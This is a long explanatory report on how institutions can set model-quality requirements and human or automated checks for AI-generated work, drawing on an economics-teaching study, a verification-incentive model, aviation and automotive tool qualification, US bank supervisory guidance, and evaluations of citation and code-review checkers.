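If nobody checks an output before release, each reader has to check it, and some readers can't. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call this work the judgement burden. They argue that it falls hardest on weaker students, because students must already know a subject to notice errors in an explanation of it. They studied what happened when a tutor did the checking for everyone.

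A compulsory first-year economics course at a British university had five weeks of microeconomics followed by five of macroeconomics. In 2024/25 the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, a tool that generates material from documents the user uploads, to make weekly podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides with quizzes. A graduate teaching assistant who taught tutorials on the course checked everything against the slides and readings. She checked whether the definitions matched, the diagrams used the course's terms, the examples suited the level and the documents supported the quiz answers. When something was vague or wrong, she changed the instructions or generated the section again. Students then received the material with a label naming her as the person who verified it.

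Microeconomics had no such material that year, and neither half had any the year before. The researchers could therefore compare the change in macroeconomics marks with the change in microeconomics marks. Each year had a different group of 85 students, and each half of the exam carried 50 marks. A mark of 30 is the boundary for an upper-second, the degree class many British employers ask for.

| | Microeconomics | Macroeconomics |
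|---|---|---|
| Average mark, 2023/24 | 35.87 | 34.12 |
| Average mark, 2024/25 | 34.26 | 34.85 |
| Students below 30, 2023/24 | 6 | 20 |
| Students below 30, 2024/25 | 16 | 9 |

The average macroeconomics mark rose by 0.73 while the microeconomics mark fell by 1.61, a relative gain of 2.34 marks for macroeconomics. The share of students below 30 was 24.7 percentage points (21 of 85 students) lower than it would have been if both halves had changed alike. About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of students, and there was no significant effect at any boundary above 31 marks.

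The average gain loses statistical significance if the researchers remove three to five of the weakest macroeconomics students from the first year, depending on how they calculate the errors. The result at the upper-second boundary still holds when they remove eight. But 10 of those 21 students reflect worse results in microeconomics, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that macroeconomics results would have got worse too. One reason to accept this assumption is that the examiners wrote the second year's paper at the same time as the first year's, as a spare, so the relative difficulty of the two halves shouldn't have changed much.

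The larger problem for deciding who should check is that no group received the same materials unchecked. The students may have benefited from the podcasts and quizzes regardless of who had checked them. They may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics because macroeconomics had better materials. Dang and Nguyen acknowledge both possibilities. Their study is evidence about AI materials and checking combined, from one course with only one earlier year for comparison. It measured exam marks rather than the errors the tutor caught.

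It is more useful as a description of a well-equipped checker. The tutor knew the subject, had a limited set of sources to check against, and could reject a draft. By her own estimate, producing and checking each week's material took about half an hour, most of it spent on checking. The five weeks therefore took 2.5 hours, or less than two minutes per student. In interviews and feedback from 36 students, several said that they trusted the material because they knew her, and that they would have doubted the AI alone. The researchers warn that students can keep trusting such a label after the checking behind it has become careless.

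### Why a sensible worker may not check

In practice the author is often the only checker and decides alone how much effort to put into checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, models that decision. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI and not check. Checking takes effort from the worker, while the institution bears most of the loss if the task fails.

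In the paper's example, a successful task earns the worker 8 points and the institution 14. If the task fails, the worker loses 6 points and the institution loses 12. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Effort is also measured in points, with the full amount deducted from the worker's total and 30 per cent of it from the institution's. Doing the task by hand takes 2.5 points of effort for a worker of moderate efficiency.

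If the worker uses AI, the share of its errors that a check catches is

detection rate = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2*αs*)

where *s* is the effort put into checking, from 0 to 1, and *α* is the worker's ability to check. Each unit of effort costs the worker a point, and a worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. For this worker the best effort works out at √(1.4/*α*) − 1/(2*α*), or zero if that is negative. With an ability of 0.5 the best effort is 0.67, which catches 40 per cent of the AI's errors. The chance of success is then 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.75, or about 76 per cent.

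| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worth to the worker | Worth to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| AI, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checked by a worker with an ability of 0.5 | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

This worker checks, and everyone gains. A worker with an ability below about 0.18 doesn't check at all, because catching the errors isn't worth the effort to them. That worker still prefers using AI to working by hand (3.1 points versus 2.0), but the institution gets 4.9 instead of 6.75. This happens even though nobody in the model is lazy or wrong about how good the AI is.

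When the ability is just above 0.18, the worker starts to check, but only a little. The institution does better than it did with hand work only when the ability exceeds about 0.37. Between those two values, a record that shows only that a check took place would look fine, even though the institution is worse off than before it bought the AI.

The shift from unchecked to lightly checked work is therefore gradual in this example. The model's sudden jumps occur between hand work and AI. A more efficient worker, who loses only 1 point by doing the task by hand, does so with a checking ability of 0.35 but switches to AI at 0.36 and puts in an effort of 0.76. The institution's payoff falls slightly, from 7.2 to about 7.05, because the worker has become just good enough at checking to find AI worthwhile. A better AI can reduce the payoff further. If its success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent,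 an equally efficient worker with a checking ability of only 0.1 switches from hand work to unchecked AI, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

One remedy in the paper is to reward workers for checking. With a reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort, workers of middling efficiency start checking at an ability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. The institution's payoff from the worker in the table rises from 7.34 to about 7.52, after deducting the reward. This works only if the institution can observe the effort, and an office that paid for minutes spent checking might get more minutes without more careful checking. Setting aside working hours for the check also reduces the burden on the worker.

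These results are theoretical, and the thresholds would move if the authors had not chosen the numbers they did to make them visible. The authors also fit the model to data from one clinician who diagnosed 38 patient cases. The clinician was right on 17 cases alone and on 15 with the AI's help, which took about a third less time. The AI alone was right on 14. This resembles the worker in the model who saves effort and catches few of the AI's errors, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the authors present the example as an illustration rather than a test.

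### Where the arrangement breaks down

Adding a second checker can let more faulty outputs through. Suppose one careful checker catches 80 per cent of faulty outputs, so that 20 in every 100 get through. A second who independently catches 80 per cent of the remainder would reduce that to 4. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 50 per cent, 25 get through. With these invented figures, two checkers do better than one careful checker only if each still catches more than about 55 per cent. That threshold is higher if they tend to overlook the same errors.

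Giving the two checkers different jobs helps prevent this. One could compare each statement in a hearing notice with the file, while the other looks for each legal requirement in the notice. Neither can then assume that the other has done the same check. When both have to make the same comparison, as with a biometric match, each should record a result before seeing the other's.

A different failure occurs when the approver sees only a fluent draft and a ticked box. The approver's signature then adds no new information beyond a name. Robinson and colleagues report that many courts now order lawyers to disclose their use of AI-generated content or to certify that they have verified it. A partner who signs such a certificate after reading only the brief relies entirely on whoever opened the sources.

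The approver can open a few of the sources without repeating the whole check. If 3 of a brief's 30 citations are wrong, an approver who opens 5 at random has only about a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This sampling protects a single brief poorly, but over several briefs it will show whether the checker is doing the work. It also makes the checker more likely to expect questions.

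Institutions are also tempted to give checking to their most junior staff, because it looks like clerical work and their time costs less. The Alabama State Bar warns that staff may lack the training to notice invented sources or misstatements of law if a lawyer leaves the use of AI entirely to them. Someone who couldn't have written a document can still check that its quotations are exact, but they usually can't tell that its reasoning is wrong or that it omits the one decision that matters. A confidently written draft gives them little reason to suspect either problem. The row should assign juniors the comparisons they can make and reserve the rest for someone who has done the work without AI.

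Juniors who only check AI drafts may never learn to write the documents themselves. The planning office could have its juniors write four of the year's 40 rezoning reports without AI. Those reports will take longer and probably need more correction, but without that practice the office may eventually have nobody who can rework a recommendation from the facts.

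## Setting model requirements for each category of work

The model tier in each row of a specification sets how good the model must be for that kind of work. A better model leaves fewer errors in the draft for the reviewer to catch, for example when a clerk compares a notice with the fee schedule.

### Data, performance and settings

A policy may allow only "approved" AI tools without explaining what the approval covers. Suppose a planning office's IT department approves a chatbot because the vendor's contract keeps residents' data private. Staff can then paste applications into it, but a planner could easily take "approved" to mean that someone has tested whether it gets height limits right, when nobody has.

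The office needs a data rule, which lists the tools that may receive each kind of information, and a separate performance rule, which lists the models that are good enough for each category of work. Lawyers and security staff can write the data rule from the contract. Only people who know the work can write the performance rule, and they have to test the models first. A new contract can change the data rule without changing how well the model performs.

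The settings rule states how staff must run the model. Many models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which is how much computation they do before answering. Staff can usually switch web search on or off and choose which documents to attach. In an invented test, a model gets 97 of 100 fee notices right with the current fee schedule attached, but only 81 without it, because it then uses old fees from its training data. An employee who opens the same model in another window and forgets to attach the schedule is not using the setup that got 97 right.

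The rules can also conflict. A model may need web search to find the current text of a regulation, but its search terms might reveal a resident's name to an outside company. The office could satisfy both rules by downloading the regulations once a month, attaching them, and testing the model with those files.

Georgia Tech's register limits staff to listed tools within an approved scope, but the fees office can't tell from a tool's listing how often the tool gets fee notices wrong. American bank supervisors have published much more detailed tiers for AI, but those don't set a minimum model either. An institution that wants a minimum will need to work out its own, and engineers who rely on software tools have long had a method for setting one.

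### When a tool needs qualification

Qualification means testing a tool for one stated use so that people can rely on its output with less checking. In aviation, the standard for airborne software is DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools developers use to write and test that software. A developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires, unless someone verifies the tool's output. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, refers developers to the section of DO-178C that contains this rule.

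The level of qualification a tool needs depends on what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous a failure of the finished software would be. The table shows the levels for two kinds of tool, as listed by Rapita Systems, which sells such tools. Level A software is the most critical, and TQL-1 is the most demanding qualification.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
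|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Fail to detect an error, where the developer has dropped or reduced another process because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same tool can therefore need a different qualification, or none, in another project. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that other industries may write their own criteria for choosing a level and then use DO-330's requirements for that level.

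The rule also applies to tools used to develop other tools. FAS, a forum on aviation software standards, advises that developers of tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must also qualify any tool they use in that work if nobody verifies its output. An office that tests a language model faces a similar problem if another AI model wrote the answer key. Someone has to check the key first, or the test may mark wrong answers as correct when they match errors in the key.

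Car makers use a more graduated rule. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, they rate each tool on two scales. Analog Devices, a chip maker, describes the first as the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if the car maker can argue that a malfunction could not lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and TI2 otherwise. The second scale is the confidence that the tool's errors will be prevented or detected, which is TD1 if high, TD2 if medium and TD3 otherwise.

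Together the ratings give a tool confidence level. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that a tool gets TCL1, which requires no qualification, if it can't affect safety or if the user's existing processes are highly likely to catch its errors. The maker has to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. A mediocre tool followed by a thorough check can therefore get TCL1 even though an excellent tool with no check may not. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the goal is a development process in which the maker has high confidence that its tools neither introduce errors nor fail to detect them, though people often assume that every tool should reach TCL1.

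The same logic applies well to office work. If a colleague compares every permit condition with the zoning rules, the planning office can use a weaker model than it could if the conditions went straight to builders. When the office reduces a check, it should require a stronger model at the same time.

But both standards make it easy to overstate what a check catches. Aviation's rule depends on whether someone verifies the output, and the car standard's on whether an error is likely to be detected. Office checks seldom catch errors as reliably as these rules assume. A check that catches 80 per cent of faulty outputs might be rated as high confidence, but it misses one in five, so if the model makes twice as many errors, twice as many get through. The office therefore needs to know the model's error rate even when somebody checks every output.

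### How US bank supervisors sort models

Banks had to manage unreliable models long before chatbots, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. From 2011, the main American guidance on managing such models was SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with their joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

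The new guidance ties the amount of oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. A model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A material model warrants more rigorous validation, which means finding out whether it performs as expected and where its limits are.

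Materiality is separate from inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it. A bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis of that use.

The guidance does not apply to language models. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces estimates, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, that the three regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

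On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners that does cover generative AI and agents. The OCC calls these "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. The table gives shortened descriptions of the framework's four illustrative tiers, as set out in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
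| 1, critical | Acts directly, with little or no chance of reversing the result | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it and can step in | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent starts sending to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision, and a person must approve the output before use | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
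| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from employees |

These tiers rank uses of AI, so help with writing code is in Tier 4 but moves to Tier 2 when it changes internal code or access to data. In the OCC's (2026) example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and assigns no fixed controls to a tier. A bank therefore can't use it to determine which model is good enough for Tier 2, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it.

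Required human approval is among the features that put a use in Tier 3, so the tier already assumes that somebody reviews the output properly. Crowell & Moring warn banks that they may have to substantiate this oversight, and that the human role must not shrink to "a nominal click". An institution that borrows the tiers should drop the assumption of proper review. It is safer to score the output as if nobody will check it, as the planning office did, and then decide which combination of model and check would reduce errors enough.

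### Models that answer differently each time

Much of the older logic assumes that a tool behaves consistently. A conventional program that converts a file correctly today will normally convert it correctly tomorrow, and a developer who finds a bug can fix it for good. But a language model may answer the same question correctly four times and wrongly the fifth, or change its answer because an employee worded the request differently.

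Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that, under the OCC's framework, a single validation may not be enough for a system whose outputs vary, or whose behaviour changes through model updates, new prompts or third-party modifications. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their validation to these features. The framework also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, since a good average can hide such events.

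Repeated runs help to find unstable cases, which a model gets right only some of the time. In an invented example, a fees office tests a model on 100 notices. The model always gets 90 of them right and gets each of the other ten right 70 per cent of the time. A single run will show about three errors, which the office might dismiss as bad luck. If the office runs every notice five times, about eight of the ten unstable notices will fail at least once. The office may then see that nearly all of these concern part-time students, and have staff write notices for those students by hand.

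However, testing 500 different notices is better than running 100 notices five times. Repeats show how consistently the model handles cases the office thought to include, but not how it would handle a type of student missing from the set.

Qualification therefore applies to language models only in a weaker form. A test can support a claim about how often a model errs on one kind of work under stated settings, but it can't show that the next output is right. Such a claim may be enough to justify checking only a sample of routine letters, but not to skip the check on an output where a single error could kill someone.

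The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor selling a model to a bank may withhold the model's code, data and methods, but still expects the bank to validate it. The bank can do much of this by comparing the model's outputs with what happened. An office that can't see inside a language model can similarly compare the model's drafts with the versions experienced staff would have released.

### Testing a model on the institution's own work

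A published benchmark, a standard test that vendors use to compare models, may help an office choose which models to try. It won't show how a model handles the office's fee schedule. The office needs a test set from its own work to check that.

The test set should start with real past cases, each with the sources the author had at the time and an answer that two experienced people accept. Choosing these cases at random shows how often the model will err in ordinary use. The office should also add difficult cases, such as a student who changes course in the middle of a term, but score them separately so that they do not inflate the error rate. A few cases should have a missing document, where the right response is to ask for it. Staff must keep all these cases out of the instructions they give the model. Using published documents is risky because the model may have seen them in training. The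 data rule also applies to tests, so the office may have to remove students' names first.

The office then sets the pass mark, before anyone sees a result. It can work backwards from the number of faulty outputs it is willing to let through. The benefits office's limit was 5 in every 1,000. If a colleague checks every letter and catches 80 per cent of the faulty ones, up to 2.5 per cent of the model's letters can be faulty. The limit falls to 0.5 per cent if nobody checks them.

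The stricter mark also requires more evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 2.5 per cent, the model must handle 119 letters without an error. For 0.5 per cent, it must handle 598. An office that wants to drop a check therefore has to test its model on about five times as many letters as one that keeps it.

A lenient pass mark on a small test can let a poor model through. The fee-notice row required at least 97 of 100 notices to be fully right. A model that gets 1.5 per cent of notices wrong will pass that test about 94 per cent of the time, but one that gets 6 per cent wrong has about a 14 per cent chance of passing. If the office tries seven models as poor as the second, it will probably approve at least one. With 400 notices and the same 97 per cent mark, the better model would pass more than 99 per cent of the time and the worse one less than 1 per cent.

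The people who score the drafts should apply the same standard used in everyday checks, without knowing which model wrote each draft. They should also record how serious each error is, since two models with the same error rate can cause very different amounts of harm.

The test result goes into a register entry like the invented one below.

| Item | Entry for fee notices |
|---|---|
| Data permission | Names, student numbers and balances; no bank details |
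| Model | The vendor's exact version identifier |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, web search off, current fee schedule attached |
| Instructions | The office's template, fourth version |
| Result | 391 of 400 notices fully right on 14 September; no demand for money that a student did not owe |
| Scorers | Two members of the fees office, who did not know which model wrote each notice |
| Retest | After any change to the items above, and every six months |
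| If the version disappears | Use another model that has passed, or write the notices by hand |

The office has to judge how much to retest after a minor change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the template hardly calls for rerunning all 400 notices, but adding a paragraph about part-time students calls for retesting those students' notices. When the vendor releases a new version, the office should run it on the same set and read the cases where the old and new versions differ. Both versions might get 391 right but fail on different notices. If the new version fails on notices that the old one always got right, checkers need to know, because they have probably stopped expecting errors there.

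Some changes to the model are unannounced. The office can check for them every Monday by rerunning twenty notices that the model has reliably got right. If a change gives the model a 10 per cent chance of failing each notice, at least one will fail about 88 per cent of the time. Steptoe also suggest that banks consider whether their contracts cover notice of material changes in what the AI does, and such notice would be worth asking for in any industry.

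If an office uses one model for everything, a single update can affect every category of work on the same day. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider such shared dependence as well as the risk of each model. To limit the risk, the office can move a light category to the new version first and keep strict ones on the old version for a few weeks, if the vendor still offers it.

### Why a tier should not name a product

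A specification becomes hard to apply as models change if it uses the simpler rule "strict work requires Model X 5 or better". Suppose that in an ordinary year the vendor releases X 6 in March and X 6 Mini in May, then withdraws X 5 in September. The rule doesn't settle whether X 6 Mini is better than X 5. It also doesn't help staff assess a rival's model, since version numbers from different vendors can't be compared. After September, staff either stop work until someone amends the specification or pick a substitute themselves.

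A rule such as "at least 388 of 400 fee notices fully right, under the registered settings" remains valid despite all of this. The register lists the products that currently meet the rule, and the specification's owner can update it in a day. The owner should also give each entry an expiry date, because people will probably forget to remove old models.

Bodies that write long-lived rules tend not to tie them to specific products. ISO's post-editing standard, for example, sets no requirements for the translation system. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and attaches its tiers to uses, which change more slowly than products.

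A requirement that names only a product can leave the model unspecified, even while the product is still on sale. Some chat services send easy questions to a cheap model and hard questions to a stronger one, or switch to a smaller model when a user reaches a limit. The employee may see the same product name throughout. Results from testing one of these models might then apply to only some of the employee's later work.

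The best remedy is to buy access that lets the office lock the model version, and to save the version identifier with each output. If the service doesn't allow that, the office can test the service as a whole, at different times of day and with requests worded the way staff word them, but the results will go out of date sooner and without warning. A service whose model version can be neither locked nor identified is a poor choice for strict work, however good its best answers are.

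If a vendor withdraws a model version before the office has tested its replacement, the office can follow the Federal Reserve's approach for banks. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model before they first use it, but accepts that they may urgently need it sooner. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limits and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. Similarly, for a category that normally gets a sample check, the office could check every output until the new model passes.

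### Paying for a better model or for a check

A better model and a check both reduce the errors that get through, so an institution has to compare their costs. In this invented example, model A costs $0.02 per output and errs in 6 per cent of outputs, while model B costs $0.40 and errs in 1.5 per cent. A check costs $10 and catches 80 per cent of faulty outputs from either model. The table adds the price of the model, the price of any check and the average loss from remaining errors.

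| Loss from an uncaught error | A, unchecked | A, checked | B, unchecked | B, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$0.32** | $10.08 | $0.48 | $10.42 |
| $300 | $18.02 | $13.62 | **$4.90** | $11.30 |
| $3,000 | $180.02 | $46.02 | $45.40 | **$19.40** |

If a faulty output causes a $300 loss, unchecked B is cheapest at $4.90 per output, which is $0.40 for the model plus 1.5 per cent of $300. If the loss is $3,000, checked B is cheapest at $19.40, because only 0.3 per cent of its outputs remain faulty after the check. That total is $10.40 for the model and the check, plus $9 in expected losses.

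Each check on B prevents 1.2 per cent of the loss (80 per cent of 1.5 per cent), so it saves more than it costs when the loss is above about $833. For A the threshold is about $208. On cost alone, a loss between those figures justifies checking A's work but not B's.

The model's price hardly affects the decision. B costs twenty times as much as A, but the difference is 38 cents, and B is worth it whenever an error costs more than about $8. An office that gives its staff the cheaper model to save money probably wastes far more on checks or mistakes. The exception is work where errors are trivial, such as meeting notes, for which A is good enough.

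The data rule can force the office to use a more expensive option. If only A may receive residents' files, the cheapest option at a loss of $300 is to use A and check its outputs, which costs $13.62 per output instead of $4.90. Over 10,000 outputs a year, the restriction costs about $87,000, which the office can compare with the price of a contract that would let B have the data.

The cheapest option may send out too many faulty outputs for the people who receive them. With B unchecked, 15 in every 1,000 outputs sent out are faulty, compared with 12 when A is checked. If the office has a limit of 5 in 1,000, it must use B and check at least five outputs in every six, even where checking none would be cheapest under the $300 calculation.

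### Whether a better model deserves a lighter check

The calculation assumes that a checker who caught 80 per cent of A's errors will also catch 80 per cent of B's. That is probably too optimistic, because improvements to a model are likely to remove the obvious errors first.

In a hypothetical breakdown, A makes 60 faulty outputs in 1,000. Forty have obvious faults, such as an amount with an extra zero, and 20 have subtle ones, such as a condition that applied only last year. A checker who catches 95 per cent of the obvious faults and half of the subtle ones finds 48 of the 60, or 80 per cent. B makes 15 faulty outputs in 1,000, 3 obvious and 12 subtle. The same checker, working just as hard, finds about 9 of the 15, or 59 per cent. About 6 faulty outputs in 1,000 then reach people, instead of the 3 expected if the checker still caught 80 per cent.

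The checker may also become less careful with the better model. Someone who checks 20 outputs a day meets more than one faulty output a day from A, but only about one every three days from B. After a few weeks of clean drafts, it takes some discipline to keep opening the sources. If the detection rate for B fell to 20 per cent, 12 faulty outputs in 1,000 would get through, the same as from A with a good check, and the office would have paid for the better model without reducing that number.

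The remaining errors may also cost more. If B's average error costs $1,200, compared with $300 for A's, a check that catches 80 per cent of B's errors is worth $14.40, and leaving B unchecked is no longer the cheapest choice. Staff may also give a better model harder work, so that the error rate from the old test no longer applies.

Checks can change over time. Checkers' hours are limited, and time spent on notices that are nearly always right leaves less for permit conditions. But if a check on B catches so few errors that it is no longer worth the time, the office may need a better check rather than none.

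Before relaxing a check, the office should measure how many errors its checkers catch, using errors like those the new model made in its own test. Test errors taken from the old model, such as wrong totals and misspelt names, would make the checkers look better than they are. If the result still supports less checking, the office should check fewer outputs thoroughly rather than all of them quickly, because quick checks miss subtle errors.

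## Using software or a second model as a checker

Many offices don't have time for thorough checks, so institutions will want software to do some of them. A fixed check follows exact rules and gives the same answer every time. Examples are looking up a citation, recomputing a total, running tests on code and confirming that every field in a form has a valid entry. A model check asks an AI model to judge something, such as whether a court decision supports the sentence that cites it, and its answer may change from one run to the next.

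Some products combine software checks with a second model. According to Above the Law's *New Tool Catches AI Hallucinations in Legal Briefs* (2026), BriefCatch's RealityCheck first compares volume numbers, courts and case names with legal databases, without using AI. A model then assesses whether the quoted words appear in the decision and whether the decision supports the lawyer's point.

### What each kind of check can settle

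The table applies both kinds to the ladder of checks for a cited source.

| Question | Fixed check | Model check | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Settles it if the database is complete and every field must match | Adds little | Sources that no database holds |
| Are the quoted words in it? | Settles it, given the full text | Helps with badly scanned text | Whether an omitted phrase changes the meaning |
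| Does it support the claim? | Can't tell | Flags likely mismatches | The decision |
| Is it still current? | Finds later editions and listed later decisions | Suggests which of them matter | Whether they affect this point |
| Is anything missing? | Settles it for items on a written list | Suggests further items | Whatever nobody thought to list |
| Does the reasoning hold? | Only for arithmetic and similar steps | Raises objections | The decision |

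A fixed check makes only the comparison someone wrote for it. For example, a program that re-adds a student's charges will confirm the total even if one of the charges is from last year. A second model can check items further down the table, but its answers are judgments, and someone has to measure how often they are wrong.

### How well citation checkers work

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports a test of five models on legal citations that researchers had verified by hand. The best published result came from GPT-5 working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web. It caught every citation to a non-existent case and 97.1 per cent of wrong case names, but only 82.6 per cent of misquotations and 84.0 per cent of misrepresented decisions. Its overall detection rate was 82.8 per cent, nearly 20 percentage points higher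 than without searching.

A law firm also needs to know how often a checker flags sound citations. If the false alarm rate were 5 per cent, for example, a brief with 40 sound citations would produce two false alarms on average. But some apparent false alarms are real errors. The Princeton agent found more than ten citation typos in appeal briefs that lawyers had written before language models existed.

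*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five academic reference checkers on documents containing invented citations. The tools often gave useful warnings, but they misread some references, worked from incomplete records and gave inconsistent results. Their databases also had gaps, and a real source missing from a database can look just like an invented one. A "not found" result doesn't prove fabrication, so a person should check the citation.

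Missing data can also make a tool too lenient. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), the developers' own account of a reference checker, examines six invented references that the tool marked as verified, all with titles almost identical to those of real papers. One scored 100 for its title and 33.3 for its authors, but the combined score of 83.3 was enough to pass. In some cases the tool failed to read the authors' names, so it scored the reference mostly on its title. A checker should require each field to match separately and treat an unreadable field as a failure.

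Buyers have little other evidence. Black, in *Fighting Hallucinations*, describes seven citation checkers for lawyers and gives prices for some, but no test results. TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI* repeats error rates of 17 and 33 per cent from a 2024 study, but those rates are for tools that answer legal research questions. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) argues that the study is out of date even for those tools.

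### When the test itself is wrong

Programmers rely on fixed checks more than people in most professions do, because they can test code automatically. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, runs such tests to check whether an AI model has fixed each one. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review every candidate problem and removing the problems with unfair tests.

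In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the audited problems, or about 82. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems its model had failed, but those 82 problems alone are 16 per cent of the benchmark.

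In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests required things nobody had asked for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1 per cent had other faults.

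OpenAI sells models that fail these tests, so it has an interest in blaming the tests. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark flawed, and OpenAI's examples are specific enough for outsiders to check.

Tests can also be too weak. Other researchers strengthened the benchmark's tests, and Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that 2,682 of the 14,446 fixes that had passed the original tests (18.6 per cent) failed the new ones. Some of those fixes may be correct, since the stronger tests can be too strict.

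OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by humans marked 200 of 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249. The engineers were also more than twice as likely as the agents to name weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as a task's main fault.

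An office's fixed checks can reject correct outputs or pass wrong ones. A program that accepts only "14 September 2026" will reject a correct notice that gives the date as 14/09/2026, and one that accepts any date will pass a notice with the wrong deadline. Before relying on a fixed check, the office should run it on past outputs that experienced staff consider right and others they know to be wrong, then have someone read every surprising result.

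### How much AI reviewers miss

Shen and colleagues used the stronger tests to measure how well models review code. They collected 90 AI-written fixes that had passed the original tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, judging by the stronger tests and a later recheck of the labels. Three Claude models then reviewed each fix at three levels of reasoning effort. The models could read the code and run their own tests. The table shows five of the nine combinations of model and effort level.

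| Reviewer | Wrong fixes accepted (of 55) | Correct fixes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low effort | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high effort | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

The best setting caught 30 of the 55 wrong fixes (55 per cent). These errors were unusually difficult because an earlier fixed check had missed all of them, so the figure is more relevant to an institution that runs a model check after a fixed one than to one that uses the model alone. If one in six fixes reaching the reviewer is wrong, as the stronger tests suggest for this software, 91.2 per cent of the fixes accepted at the best setting would be correct, compared with 83.3 per cent before review.

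The labels are the study's main weakness. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, a model that classified the cases judged that the original problem report may not require the behavior the failing test checks for. Some of the reviewers' apparent misses may therefore have been correct decisions. Without those 32 fixes, the study no longer shows clearly that high effort beats low effort. Two of the authors are from Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that relies on AI review, so the firm had little to gain from unflattering results.

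*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes traced to known defects. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1 per cent, although 78.0 per cent of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by whether its comments seemed sensible would probably have thought it was a good checker. The projects had originally accepted these changes, defects included, so the test doesn't show that people would have done better.

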